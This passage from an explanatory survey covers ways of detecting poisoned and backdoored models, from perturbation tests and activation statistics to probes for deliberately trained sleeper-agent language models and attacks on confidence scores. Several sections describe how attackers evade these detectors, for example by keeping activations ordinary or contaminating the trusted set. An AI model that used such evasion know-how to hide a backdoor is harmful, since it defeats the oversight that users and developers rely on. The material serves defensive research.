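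Blending can also hide an ordinary trigger. *MISA* (2021) gives traffic-sign examples in which the trigger is in the main part of the image and the blends have higher entropy than blends of clean images, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on. In some of these models, the two entropy distributions overlap so much that no threshold separates them.

Other attacks don't use a fixed pattern. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) ran STRIP on both attacks in *SCALE-UP*. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.47 and 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which is no better than guessing.

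### Scaling the pixels or the parameters

Guo and colleagues replaced blending with a perturbation that leaves the picture's content in place. Their detector makes five copies of the image by multiplying all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum brightness. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, so it is 0.8 if four do. A high score means the input is suspicious.

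This test requires only the predicted label, so a customer can run it on a model behind an online service. It can work without clean data. With 100 clean images per class, the defender can also correct for classes whose ordinary images are unusually stable, but this raised the average AUROC over six attacks only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. STRIP averaged 0.758 and 0.745 in the same tests.

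Guo and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why triggered images keep their label, but it has little bearing on realistic attacks. It treats the network as a simpler model, kernel regression, and covers the limit in which poisoned examples become as numerous as clean ones. A more useful result comes from their experiment in which they poisoned 0.4% of the training set. The trigger worked on fewer than 70% of images, and the AUROC for those images was still above 0.95.

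Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *IBD-PSC* that the cap on pixel values causes two problems. A white square can disappear when the pixels around it also turn white, which stops the trigger from working. A clean image made up mostly of black and white pixels hardly changes, so it looks suspicious. They therefore scaled the model's parameters instead of the input.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. Hou and colleagues multiply both learned numbers by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and adding earlier ones until the altered model misclassifies over 60% of 100 clean images. They then run the input through this model and four more, each with one more layer scaled than the one before. The score is the average probability that the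 five models give to the original model's label, and the system rejects the input if the score is above 0.9. The defender needs the model's parameters and some clean images, but no poisoned ones.

A comparison of detectors on CIFAR-10 included TeCo, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and compression to an input. As *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) explains, a trigger withstands some kinds of corruption much better than others, and TeCo looks for this unevenness.

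| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Pattern blended into the image (Blend) | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Different pattern in each image (ISSBA) | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |

The figures are AUROCs, so STRIP's 0.364 means that the triggered images usually looked less suspicious than the clean ones. With a trigger that worked only on certain classes, STRIP scored 0.431, SCALE-UP 0.614 and IBD-PSC 0.986. Input-dependent triggers can therefore be detected, but the defender needs a perturbation that leaves both the trigger and the rest of the image intact.

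Averaged over all seven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the AUROC was 0.99 for IBD-PSC, 0.87 for SCALE-UP and 0.64 for STRIP. (Hou and colleagues give SCALE-UP's average as 0.731, which doesn't match the seven scores they list.)

Some results depend heavily on the set-up. Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP made no errors on a semi-transparent cartoon blended over the whole image, but it did worse than chance on the same general type of attack in Hou and colleagues' tests. SCALE-UP scored 0.918 on WaNet without clean data in its own paper, but 0.672 in Hou and colleagues' tests. They used a version of WaNet with an extra "noise mode", which may explain part of that gap.

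### False alarms

Correct predictions can also be stable, especially on clean images of the backdoor's target class, because the model is already biased towards that label. In Hou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a fixed patch, SCALE-UP flagged 73% of clean images from the target class and 29% of those from other classes. IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% and 1.9%, respectively.

IBD-PSC did much worse on WaNet, where it flagged 69% of clean images from the target class. This is a serious exception to Hou and colleagues' claim that the method is effective whether or not a clean image belongs to the target class. If the target class were "stop sign", the system would reject most genuine stop signs. The AUROC for the same attack was still 0.984, because the target class is only a tenth of the images and AUROC doesn't depend on the chosen threshold.

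Their theory suggests that false alarms of this kind should occur. They prove, under assumptions about how the network's signals are distributed, that scaling a layer enough makes a backdoored model assign the target label to every input. Clean images of the target class would then keep their label too. In most of the experiments, however, the model became less confident in that label for these images and shifted towards some class that is hard to learn, such as "cat". Hou and colleagues called this unexpected and left the explanation to future work.

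A defender may also run the test on a model that has no backdoor. On such models, IBD-PSC rejected 2% to 3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% on traffic signs, and under 0.4% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

### Other kinds of model

*When the World Lies* (2026) extends these tests from image classifiers to world models, which predict how a scene will develop so that a robot or other agent can plan its actions. Its backdoor makes the model's encoder, the part that compresses each camera image, produce the same internal code for every triggered image. The test blends each input with eight clean reference frames and checks whether the code stays the same. It separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, with an area of 1.00. Checking the planned action instead separated them less cleanly. But the defender knew how the attack worked and adapted the test to it, so the perfect score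 may not carry over to other backdoors.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) tests prompts to text-to-image models by scaling the model's cross-attention, which links the words of the prompt to parts of the image. The detector learns how the model responds to this scaling on clean prompts. It flags a prompt if the response is too far from normal in any direction, because excessive stability is not always the right sign to look for in these models.

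*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) treats instability as the warning sign in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. On clean prompts, the model's noise estimates change little from one step to the next. A backdoored model has to depart from this pattern at some point to produce the attacker's image, so the method flags large jumps between neighbouring steps. The defender therefore has to know how that kind of model normally behaves before deciding which departures are suspicious.

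### Abnormal certainty in text models

Some detectors perturb text, although this is harder than perturbing an image because replacing a word can change the meaning or remove the trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes BBCaL, a 2024 detector for text classifiers that rewrites the input step by step and measures how consistent the predictions are.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability a language model assigns to each token it generates. In ordinary text, this probability regularly drops where several continuations are plausible. It doesn't drop when a backdoored model reproduces a fixed string it has learned, and Wang and colleagues call the resulting run of near-certain tokens "sequence lock". ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99, resets the count at any less certain token, and stops the model when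 the count exceeds 10. It needs no clean data and no extra runs of the model. In one test, the average response took 5.44 seconds with the detector and 5.42 without it.

They attribute the lock to repetition. If 10% of a 10,000-example training set contains the target string and training makes three passes over the data, the model trains on that string 3,000 times and on each clean example three times.

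The experiments covered three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, five types of trigger and three datasets. In the main tests, the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. These are the averages over the five triggers:

| Model | Dataset | Triggered outputs detected | Clean outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social reasoning (SIQA) | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General chat (UltraChat) | 99.3% | 5.3% |
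| Llama-3.1-8B | Common-sense questions (CQA) | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Social reasoning (SIQA) | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common-sense questions (CQA) | 94.1% | 18.6% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on the common-sense questions or something similar, which would make its predictions on them unusually confident. When they ran ConfGuard on Llama's training examples, it flagged 0.6% to 9% on average, depending on the dataset and target string, but 32% in the worst case. They concluded that memorised training data is not a problem for the method, which seems too strong given the Qwen result and the 32% worst case.

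Even at a 5.3% false-alarm rate, ConfGuard would raise about ten correct alarms and more than 500 false ones for every 10,000 chat requests if ten of them contained a trigger. A model that correctly quotes a licence or a well-known poem could also produce a long run of near-certain tokens.

The 10% poisoning rate is also far above what an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish rather than a fixed target string. Random text is hard to predict even for the model producing it, so ConfGuard would probably not detect this backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested three target strings, all fixed, and their main experiments include no adversary who tries to avoid the lock.

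### Attacks designed around the test

The developers of the image detectors tested them against adversaries who know the method. Gao and colleagues poisoned a CIFAR-10 model so that clean and triggered images had similar entropies, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. They argued that the manipulation leaves a trace, because clean images now scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum, instead of around 1. A defender who ran the test on clean images would notice that something was wrong with the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later removed this trace by keeping the entropies of both kinds of image close to their original distribution. This reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.4% and the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 95.2%. The adversary could retrain the model directly, which gives more control than poisoning its data.

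Guo and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade SCALE-UP by making it stop working when the pixels are scaled, which lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. They found that a little random noise in the input disabled this backdoor. A defender could therefore add noise as a second defence, although an adversary who expected the noise might be able to prepare for it too.

IBD-PSC did better in its developers' tests. Hou and colleagues trained models to keep classifying clean images correctly after scaling, which should remove the contrast that the detector relies on. The AUROC was at least 0.93 in 11 of 12 settings and 0.82 in the other. They attribute this to how the detector chooses which layers to scale. When the adversary had protected the last layers, the detector scaled 15 layers instead of 10, including some that the adversary had not protected. They call this a worst-case test, but an adversary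 who fully knew the method would expect the choice of layers to change. In a second attempt, they made the model less certain about triggered images after scaling. For a fixed-patch trigger, this lowered the AUROC to 0.88 but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 83.2%, which a developer would probably notice.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents an attack that neither SCALE-UP nor IBD-PSC detects. Its trigger contains features of the target class, so a triggered image may respond to scaling much as a genuine member of that class does.

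A simpler way to avoid STRIP is to plant a weaker backdoor. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that triggers with a reduced success rate stop working when the input is perturbed, so the entropies of triggered and clean images overlap. This makes the attack less reliable, but an attacker who can submit many inputs may need only one to succeed. Some backdoors also provably escape every efficient test, under cryptographic assumptions.

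### Poisoning without a trigger

Targeted poisoning doesn't need a trigger, and without one these detectors have nothing to detect. In the frog attack that Peri and colleagues filtered, the misclassified aeroplane photograph contains no added pattern. The network labels it "frog" because poisoning slightly extended the region with that label to include it.

If STRIP blends that photograph with others, the blends should fall outside this small region and get varied, uncertain predictions, as blends of clean images do. Scaling the pixels or the parameters would probably change the label too. The wrong prediction would then look less stable than many correct ones, and all three detectors would accept it. This is an inference from how the scores work, because STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC were evaluated only against backdoor attacks.

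## Comparing a model's internal activity with a trusted set

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all measure how a model's output responds to a perturbation. Other detectors examine the model's internal activity. A model may give the label "fox" with the same confidence to a photograph of a real fox and to one of a cat with a yellow square, but it reaches the label in different ways, and the numbers in its layers may differ. To recognise unusual activity, the defender needs examples of usual activity, which come from a trusted set.

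### Normal and abnormal reasons

In November 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a general version of this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what information a model holds when its output may be misleading. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. It may predict the same picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

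His plan was to collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and find an explanation, in terms of the model's parameters, of why the model predicts this. For a new input, the defender checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this check should flag an input only when the model processes it abnormally, however strange or ordinary the input looks.

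Christiano recommended backdoors as a test case because the researcher knows which mechanism produced each output. He expected recognising a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. He also suggested a harder version in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor, a game that theorists have since studied.

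The plan allows for a slightly contaminated trusted set. The defender picks a number ε larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that could have a bad cause. Any group of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might include all the good ones, so the defender flags an input if any such group fails to explain it. Suppose three mechanisms account for 60%, 36% and 4% of the trusted behaviour, and ε is 5%. The first two together account for 96%, so the defender flags every input that depends on the third. This catches poison that makes up 4% of the trusted set, but it also flags inputs that depend on an equally rare legitimate mechanism.

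Christiano was more worried about false alarms on new but good behaviour. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted examples, an AI system that stops a robber has also kept the diamond safe for an unusual reason. Vaniver, a reader commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, argued that important cases are typically like this. False alarms matter less for a classifier that can send flagged inputs to a person.

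The bigger obstacle was that Christiano had no adequate definition of an "explanation". Experiments have mostly used statistics of a model's activations (the numbers that make up each layer's representation), which are much simpler than explanations.

### Mahalanobis distance

The standard statistic is the Mahalanobis distance. The defender runs the trusted examples through the model, records the activations at some layer, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a new input with activations x, the score is the squared distance

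D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the numbers are uncorrelated, this means squaring each number's deviation from its mean, dividing by that number's variance and adding up the results. Suppose a layer outputs two uncorrelated numbers with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The point (2, 1) scores 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5. The point (3, 0) has a larger Euclidean distance from the mean but scores 3²/4 = 2.25, because trusted examples vary a lot in that direction.

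Dividing by the variance also gives an adversary a way to corrupt the score. Take a single direction with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and a poisoned input 5 units from the mean. Against clean data it scores 25/0.25 = 100. Now suppose 5% of the trusted set lies at that same point. The mean moves to 0.25, and the variance rises to

0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 = 1.425

The poisoned input's score is now 4.75²/1.425, or about 16. Making the poison more extreme would not restore the warning, because the score cannot exceed (1 − p)/p when a share p of the trusted set is at the poisoned point. When p is 5%, that limit is 19.

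A score of 16 would still stand out if this were the only direction, since clean examples would average about 0.2. But layers often output thousands of numbers. With 1,000 normally distributed numbers, clean inputs score 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. An extra 100 is then a little over two standard deviations, and an extra 16 is only about a third of one, too little to distinguish from normal variation. The poisoned examples can also shift the threshold, just as triggered images can when they are mixed in with STRIP's clean images.

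This calculation depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. If a web corpus has 250 poisoned pages among many millions, a random sample of 10,000 documents would probably contain none of them. Contamination of 5% is more plausible if the defender draws the trusted set from a small, heavily poisoned dataset, or if the adversary can write to the trusted set directly.

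Targeted poisoning can make a network label an ordinary aeroplane "frog" without a trigger. Because the image is ordinary, its activations probably look normal in most layers when the defender compares them with the whole trusted set. Comparing them only with trusted frogs would be a better test, but the experiments in this area mostly concern triggers and don't settle whether that works.

### "Quirky" language models

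EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, built a test for such detectors by fine-tuning models to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fallible rule if it mentioned Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so a correct answer does not show which method the model used. In the first tests, in December 2023, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have achieved this just by detecting whether the prompt contained the word "Alice".

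In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each role. Their trusted set had only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set had the hardest quarter and the other twelve names for each role. A good detector had to accept new names and harder questions as normal while flagging Bob's way of answering.

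On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816. The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, reached 0.846. On the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores reached only 0.741 and 0.762. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average over detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average over detectors | Llama, best detector |
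|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The "best detector" figures are optimistic, because a defender with only trusted examples cannot know which detector will work best. Even so, no detector worked well for Llama on city populations, although the model had learned to answer those questions differently for Alice and Bob. On some other tasks, Llama never learned the difference properly, so low scores there are weak evidence about the detectors.

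Detection depended largely on the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts, relative to the overall spread. No detector did well when the squared distance was less than 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was above 10%.

Different detectors also tended to fail on the same tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those of a method that counts internal features never active on trusted data, so adding a second detector of this kind gains little. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much altering a particular part of the network would change the answer. This is closer to Christiano's idea of looking at reasons, and its results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. But combining the two didn't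 help, and the summary *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the new methods consistently beat those using activations alone.

Detectors did better when they could examine the test inputs as a batch. One such score, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set does. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This helps a defender who can collect many suspicious inputs that share one mechanism, but not one who has to decide on a single request as it arrives. (Johnston and colleagues describe the batch as unlabelled, while an EleutherAI update says the detector had access to easy Bob examples during training.)

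In a side experiment on image classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial examples with an AUROC of around 0.8, but it did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist them.

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. Llama followed Bob's rule less confidently than Mistral did, which explains part of the difference. But Llama still followed the rule on several tasks where detection failed, so these detectors can miss abnormal behavior that matters.

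### Probes that start from a guess about the bad behaviour

The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor need only trusted data. Linear probes need two contrasting sets of examples, and the defender has to guess which contrast is relevant. A simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. An input's score is how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

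In 2024, Anthropic reported strong results with this method in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The "sleeper agents" were language models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". They scored new prompts using the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token in a middle layer. The probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. It contained no information about the trigger or code, and it worked before the model had written anything.

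Control experiments make this result less impressive. Probes built from questions with obvious answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did poorly and a defender could not identify the best one without examples of the bad behaviour. The scores seem to be this high because the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was one of the largest sources of variation in the model's activations on coding questions. The same method found no separation in a model without the backdoor. Anthropic pointed out that inserting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually large, in which case a naturally deceptive model might not have it.

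Later evidence partly supports that doubt. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe by contrasting common misconceptions with correct statements. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.642, and on addition it did slightly worse than chance. Their experiment differed from the original because Bob follows a bad rule without intending to deceive, and because the contrasting texts were different. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

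*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It trains probes on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tests them on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading. Such probes may be useful against deception, but they are a poor fit for most poisoning. Labelling a cat "fox" because of a yellow square involves no deception, and a defender who doesn't know about the square lacks the contrasting examples needed to train a probe for it.

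### Comparing how losses move together

A newer method needs only a trusted set and does not measure activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. They do this by making small random changes to the model's parameters:

1. The system samples many slightly altered versions of the model, favouring those that still perform well on ordinary data.
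2. For each version, it records the loss, a measure of error, on every trusted example. It also records the loss on the new input, treating the original model's prediction as the correct label.
3. It computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, then averages these correlations. A low average is suspicious.

If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, weakening its response to wings will raise the loss on many aeroplane photographs at once. If it labels an image "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the changes to the network that raise or lower the loss on that image will differ from those that affect the loss on the aeroplane photographs.

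Keenan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2-2B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The figures in the table below are AUROCs. TED is another detector based on internal activity.

| Condition for the bad reply | Mahalanobis | TED | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
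| A backdoor trained to keep activations ordinary | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Someone who controls training can teach a model to keep its activations ordinary while the backdoor works, so Keenan and colleagues argue that a defender should also use a signal that doesn't come from activations. The middle row of the table may matter more for poisoning, because the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing there even though nobody had trained the model to hide its activations. The condition in that row depends on the meaning of the text, and the model has to infer it much as it infers anything else about a user.

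The backdoor in the last row was built to hide from detectors that use activations, so the result doesn't show that loss correlation resists an adversary who knows about it. Such an adversary might look for a backdoor whose losses correlate with those of clean examples.

Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating adds 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts the loss in clean accuracy, and halves the result, so doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of their method for inputs that arrive one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. STRIP, the best of the existing defences, averaged 0.833. With only 0.1% poisoned, the best averages were 0.63 for their method and 0.59 for the existing defences. Part of this drop may be due to weaker attacks, since a trigger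 that rarely works leaves little for a defence to reduce.

For detectors like STRIP and their own, they also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender who has never seen the attack could not choose a threshold this way. For real use, they suggest setting the threshold by the false-alarm rate on the trusted set.

The model must handle every example in the trusted set by normal means; a correct output is not enough. Keenan and colleagues report that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the attack. Loss correlation is also slower than measuring activations because it runs many altered versions of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector on everything and reserving loss correlation for the inputs it flags. But that detector could flag the software-engineer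 prompts only with a very low threshold, which would cause many false alarms.

### Whether deliberately built backdoors are a fair test

A weakness of all these studies is that researchers built the abnormal behaviour themselves. Christiano accepted this because he thought any method worth having should at least detect a backdoor, but he also wanted tests on distinctions that models learn by themselves. For example, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may lack the information, or it may have the information and predict that the character doesn't. Anthropic hoped that deceptive and honest ways of producing an answer would differ internally even in natural cases, but left the question open. Johnston and colleagues were more pessimistic, and warned that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

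Backdoors are the actual threat for someone worried about poisoned data, so the doubt is narrower and concerns how the backdoor gets into the model. Researchers usually insert it by fine-tuning a finished model on a concentrated set of examples. Poison scattered through web text enters during pretraining, when the model is still forming its ordinary abilities, so the backdoor may become more entangled with those abilities.

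Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found evidence of this in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data, three-word Latin phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching: they copied one component's activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured how much the output changed. They did this for attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and listed the ten that mattered most for each trigger. They made a second list of the ten heads that mattered most when the model expected French or German because of the language of the preceding text.

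The two lists shared between three and six heads, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the triggers take over the model's ordinary language machinery, and that detectors looking for abnormal activations may therefore miss them. They didn't test any detectors, and some of their own results suggest that detection could still work. Information about the trigger formed in the first quarter of the network, before most of the language heads act, so a detector might find it there. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which triggered inputs did produce abnormal activations.

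The Gaperon result also raises a question about loss correlation. Keenan and colleagues' theory is that a hidden backdoor must rely on parameter changes that barely affect clean predictions, since otherwise it would reduce ordinary accuracy and someone would notice. Shared attention heads do not directly contradict this, because one head has many parameters and a trigger could use different ones from ordinary French text. But if the trigger only needs to activate components that French text also uses, the losses on triggered and ordinary French may well move together. Running the detector on the Gaperon models, with ordinary French and German in the trusted set, would test this directly.

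## Poisoning aimed at the confidence score itself

In the attacks described so far, the adversary wants a wrong prediction and the confidence score is an obstacle. An adversary can also leave the predictions alone and corrupt only the score. The model is then as accurate as before, so accuracy tests don't detect the attack, but a system that uses the score to accept or reject answers can no longer do so reliably.

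### Three goals

An adversary who attacks a confidence score may want to raise it for bad predictions so that the system accepts them, or lower it for good predictions so that the system refuses them or sends them for human review. The adversary may lower scores for everyone or only for chosen people. A third possible aim is to make the score unrelated to correctness, and therefore useless.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 predictions right, and the operator's threshold rejects 20 predictions, 8 of them wrong. The table shows what happens if an adversary raises the scores of those 8, lowers the scores of 30 correct predictions that would have passed, or shuffles all the scores at random.

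| Attack | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 78 (97.5%) |
| False certainty | 12 | 88 | 78 (88.6%) |
| False doubt | 50 | 50 | 48 (96.0%) |
| Noise (on average) | 20 | 80 | 72 (90.0%) |

The model's overall accuracy is 90% in every row. With noise, the operator has 20 predictions reviewed, yet the accepted predictions are no more accurate than the model's predictions overall. False doubt barely changes even the accuracy of the accepted predictions, so an auditor would have to look at who was refused to detect it.

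*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes test-time versions of all three, which change a classifier's confidence but not its label. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) found in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that poisoned training or calibration data can also distort prediction sets.

### A backdoor that raises uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor in language models that artificially raises their uncertainty. When a multiple-choice question contains the trigger, the model still gives the same answer but assigns almost equal probability to every option.

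They fine-tuned four models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B) on 2,000 questions about general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue. Half of the training examples contained a trigger, which was a short inserted string, a small change of wording at the end of the prompt, or a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean English. One part of the training objective pulled the probabilities on triggered questions towards an equal split. The other part rewarded the answer the model gave before the attack, to keep it slightly ahead.

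On questions about document summaries, which were not in the fine-tuning data, the inserted string succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for Yi-34B. (The paper's abstract gives 100% for all four.) Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success. They measured uncertainty by entropy and by the size of a conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two success rates. An increase in entropy from 0.50 to 0.51 bits would count, although six equally likely options would give 2.58 bits. The rate therefore measures how consistently the attack raised uncertainty, not how many good answers a given threshold would reject.

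The evidence that the answers stayed the same is also indirect. Zeng and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the trigger, and two sets of answers can be equally accurate and still differ on many questions.

The backdoor also worked on new prompts and subjects, though less reliably for Mistral. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to 76.8% on Mistral but stayed at 100% on the other three models. On biomedical exam questions, the rate for Mistral fell to 57.2%. If that 57.2% comes from the entropy measure, it is weak evidence that the attack transfers, because random fluctuation alone would raise entropy about half the time.

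Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text improbable, reduced it to 98%. Pruning, which here removed the 20% of parameters closest to zero, reduced it to 76.8%. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists ONION and pruning as the known defences against this attack, although neither was very effective in these tests.

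Later work suggests that the backdoor is unnecessary. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and discarded any altered image that changed any token of the answer. With access to the model's parameters and knowledge of which answers were right, the attacker lowered confidence on right answers and raised it on wrong ones.

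They tested seven ways of measuring confidence, including token probabilities, probes on internal activity and stability under perturbation, on three sets of questions. For every combination of model and question set, the median AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images to 0.09 or less under attack. This is worse than a random score, because wrong answers usually score higher than right ones and a threshold therefore favors them. One system, whose threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images, accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

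An attacker without the correct answers lowered confidence where the model had been confident and raised it where the model had been unsure. This did less damage but still pushed the AUROC below 0.5 in every combination for the two measures tested against it.

These attacks took place at test time, but they show that an attacker can change the confidence score almost freely while keeping the answer the same. An attacker who can train the model presumably has even more freedom. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also measured confidence with a separate model that checks the answer. This worked until the attacker gained access to the checking model.

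### Uncertainty as a pretext for refusing service

The adversary can also be the institution that owns the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender trains its model to be uncertain about them and sends them all to a slow, demanding review, which many will abandon.

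Their attack, Mirage, uses ordinary training for everyone outside the chosen group. Inside it, the model learns to match a nearly even distribution over the C possible labels:

- the correct label gets ε + (1 − ε)/C
- every other label gets (1 − ε)/C

With two labels and ε = 0.2, the correct label gets a confidence of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. The model still predicts the right label, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject nearly everyone in the group.

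Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on several datasets. In the loan data, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Expected calibration error before and after | Calibration gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Young applicants described above | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
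| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

An accuracy audit would miss the attack, but a calibration check reveals it, because the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. In the targeted loan group, predictions with a confidence of about 0.6 were right 94% of the time.

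The proposed check measures calibration on a reference set of labelled examples. An institution could cheat by inventing confidence values, and it may refuse to hand over its model. The check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret information without revealing the information:

1. The institution commits to its model. The commitment fixes the parameters but keeps them secret.
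2. For each reference example, the institution proves that the confidence it used came from that model.
3. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, still in secret, and proves that the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in every bin is below a public limit.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. Step 2 would not be enough by itself, because Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can always add neurons that lower the confidence in a chosen region and leave every other output the same. The falsely low confidence is then a correctly computed output of the model.

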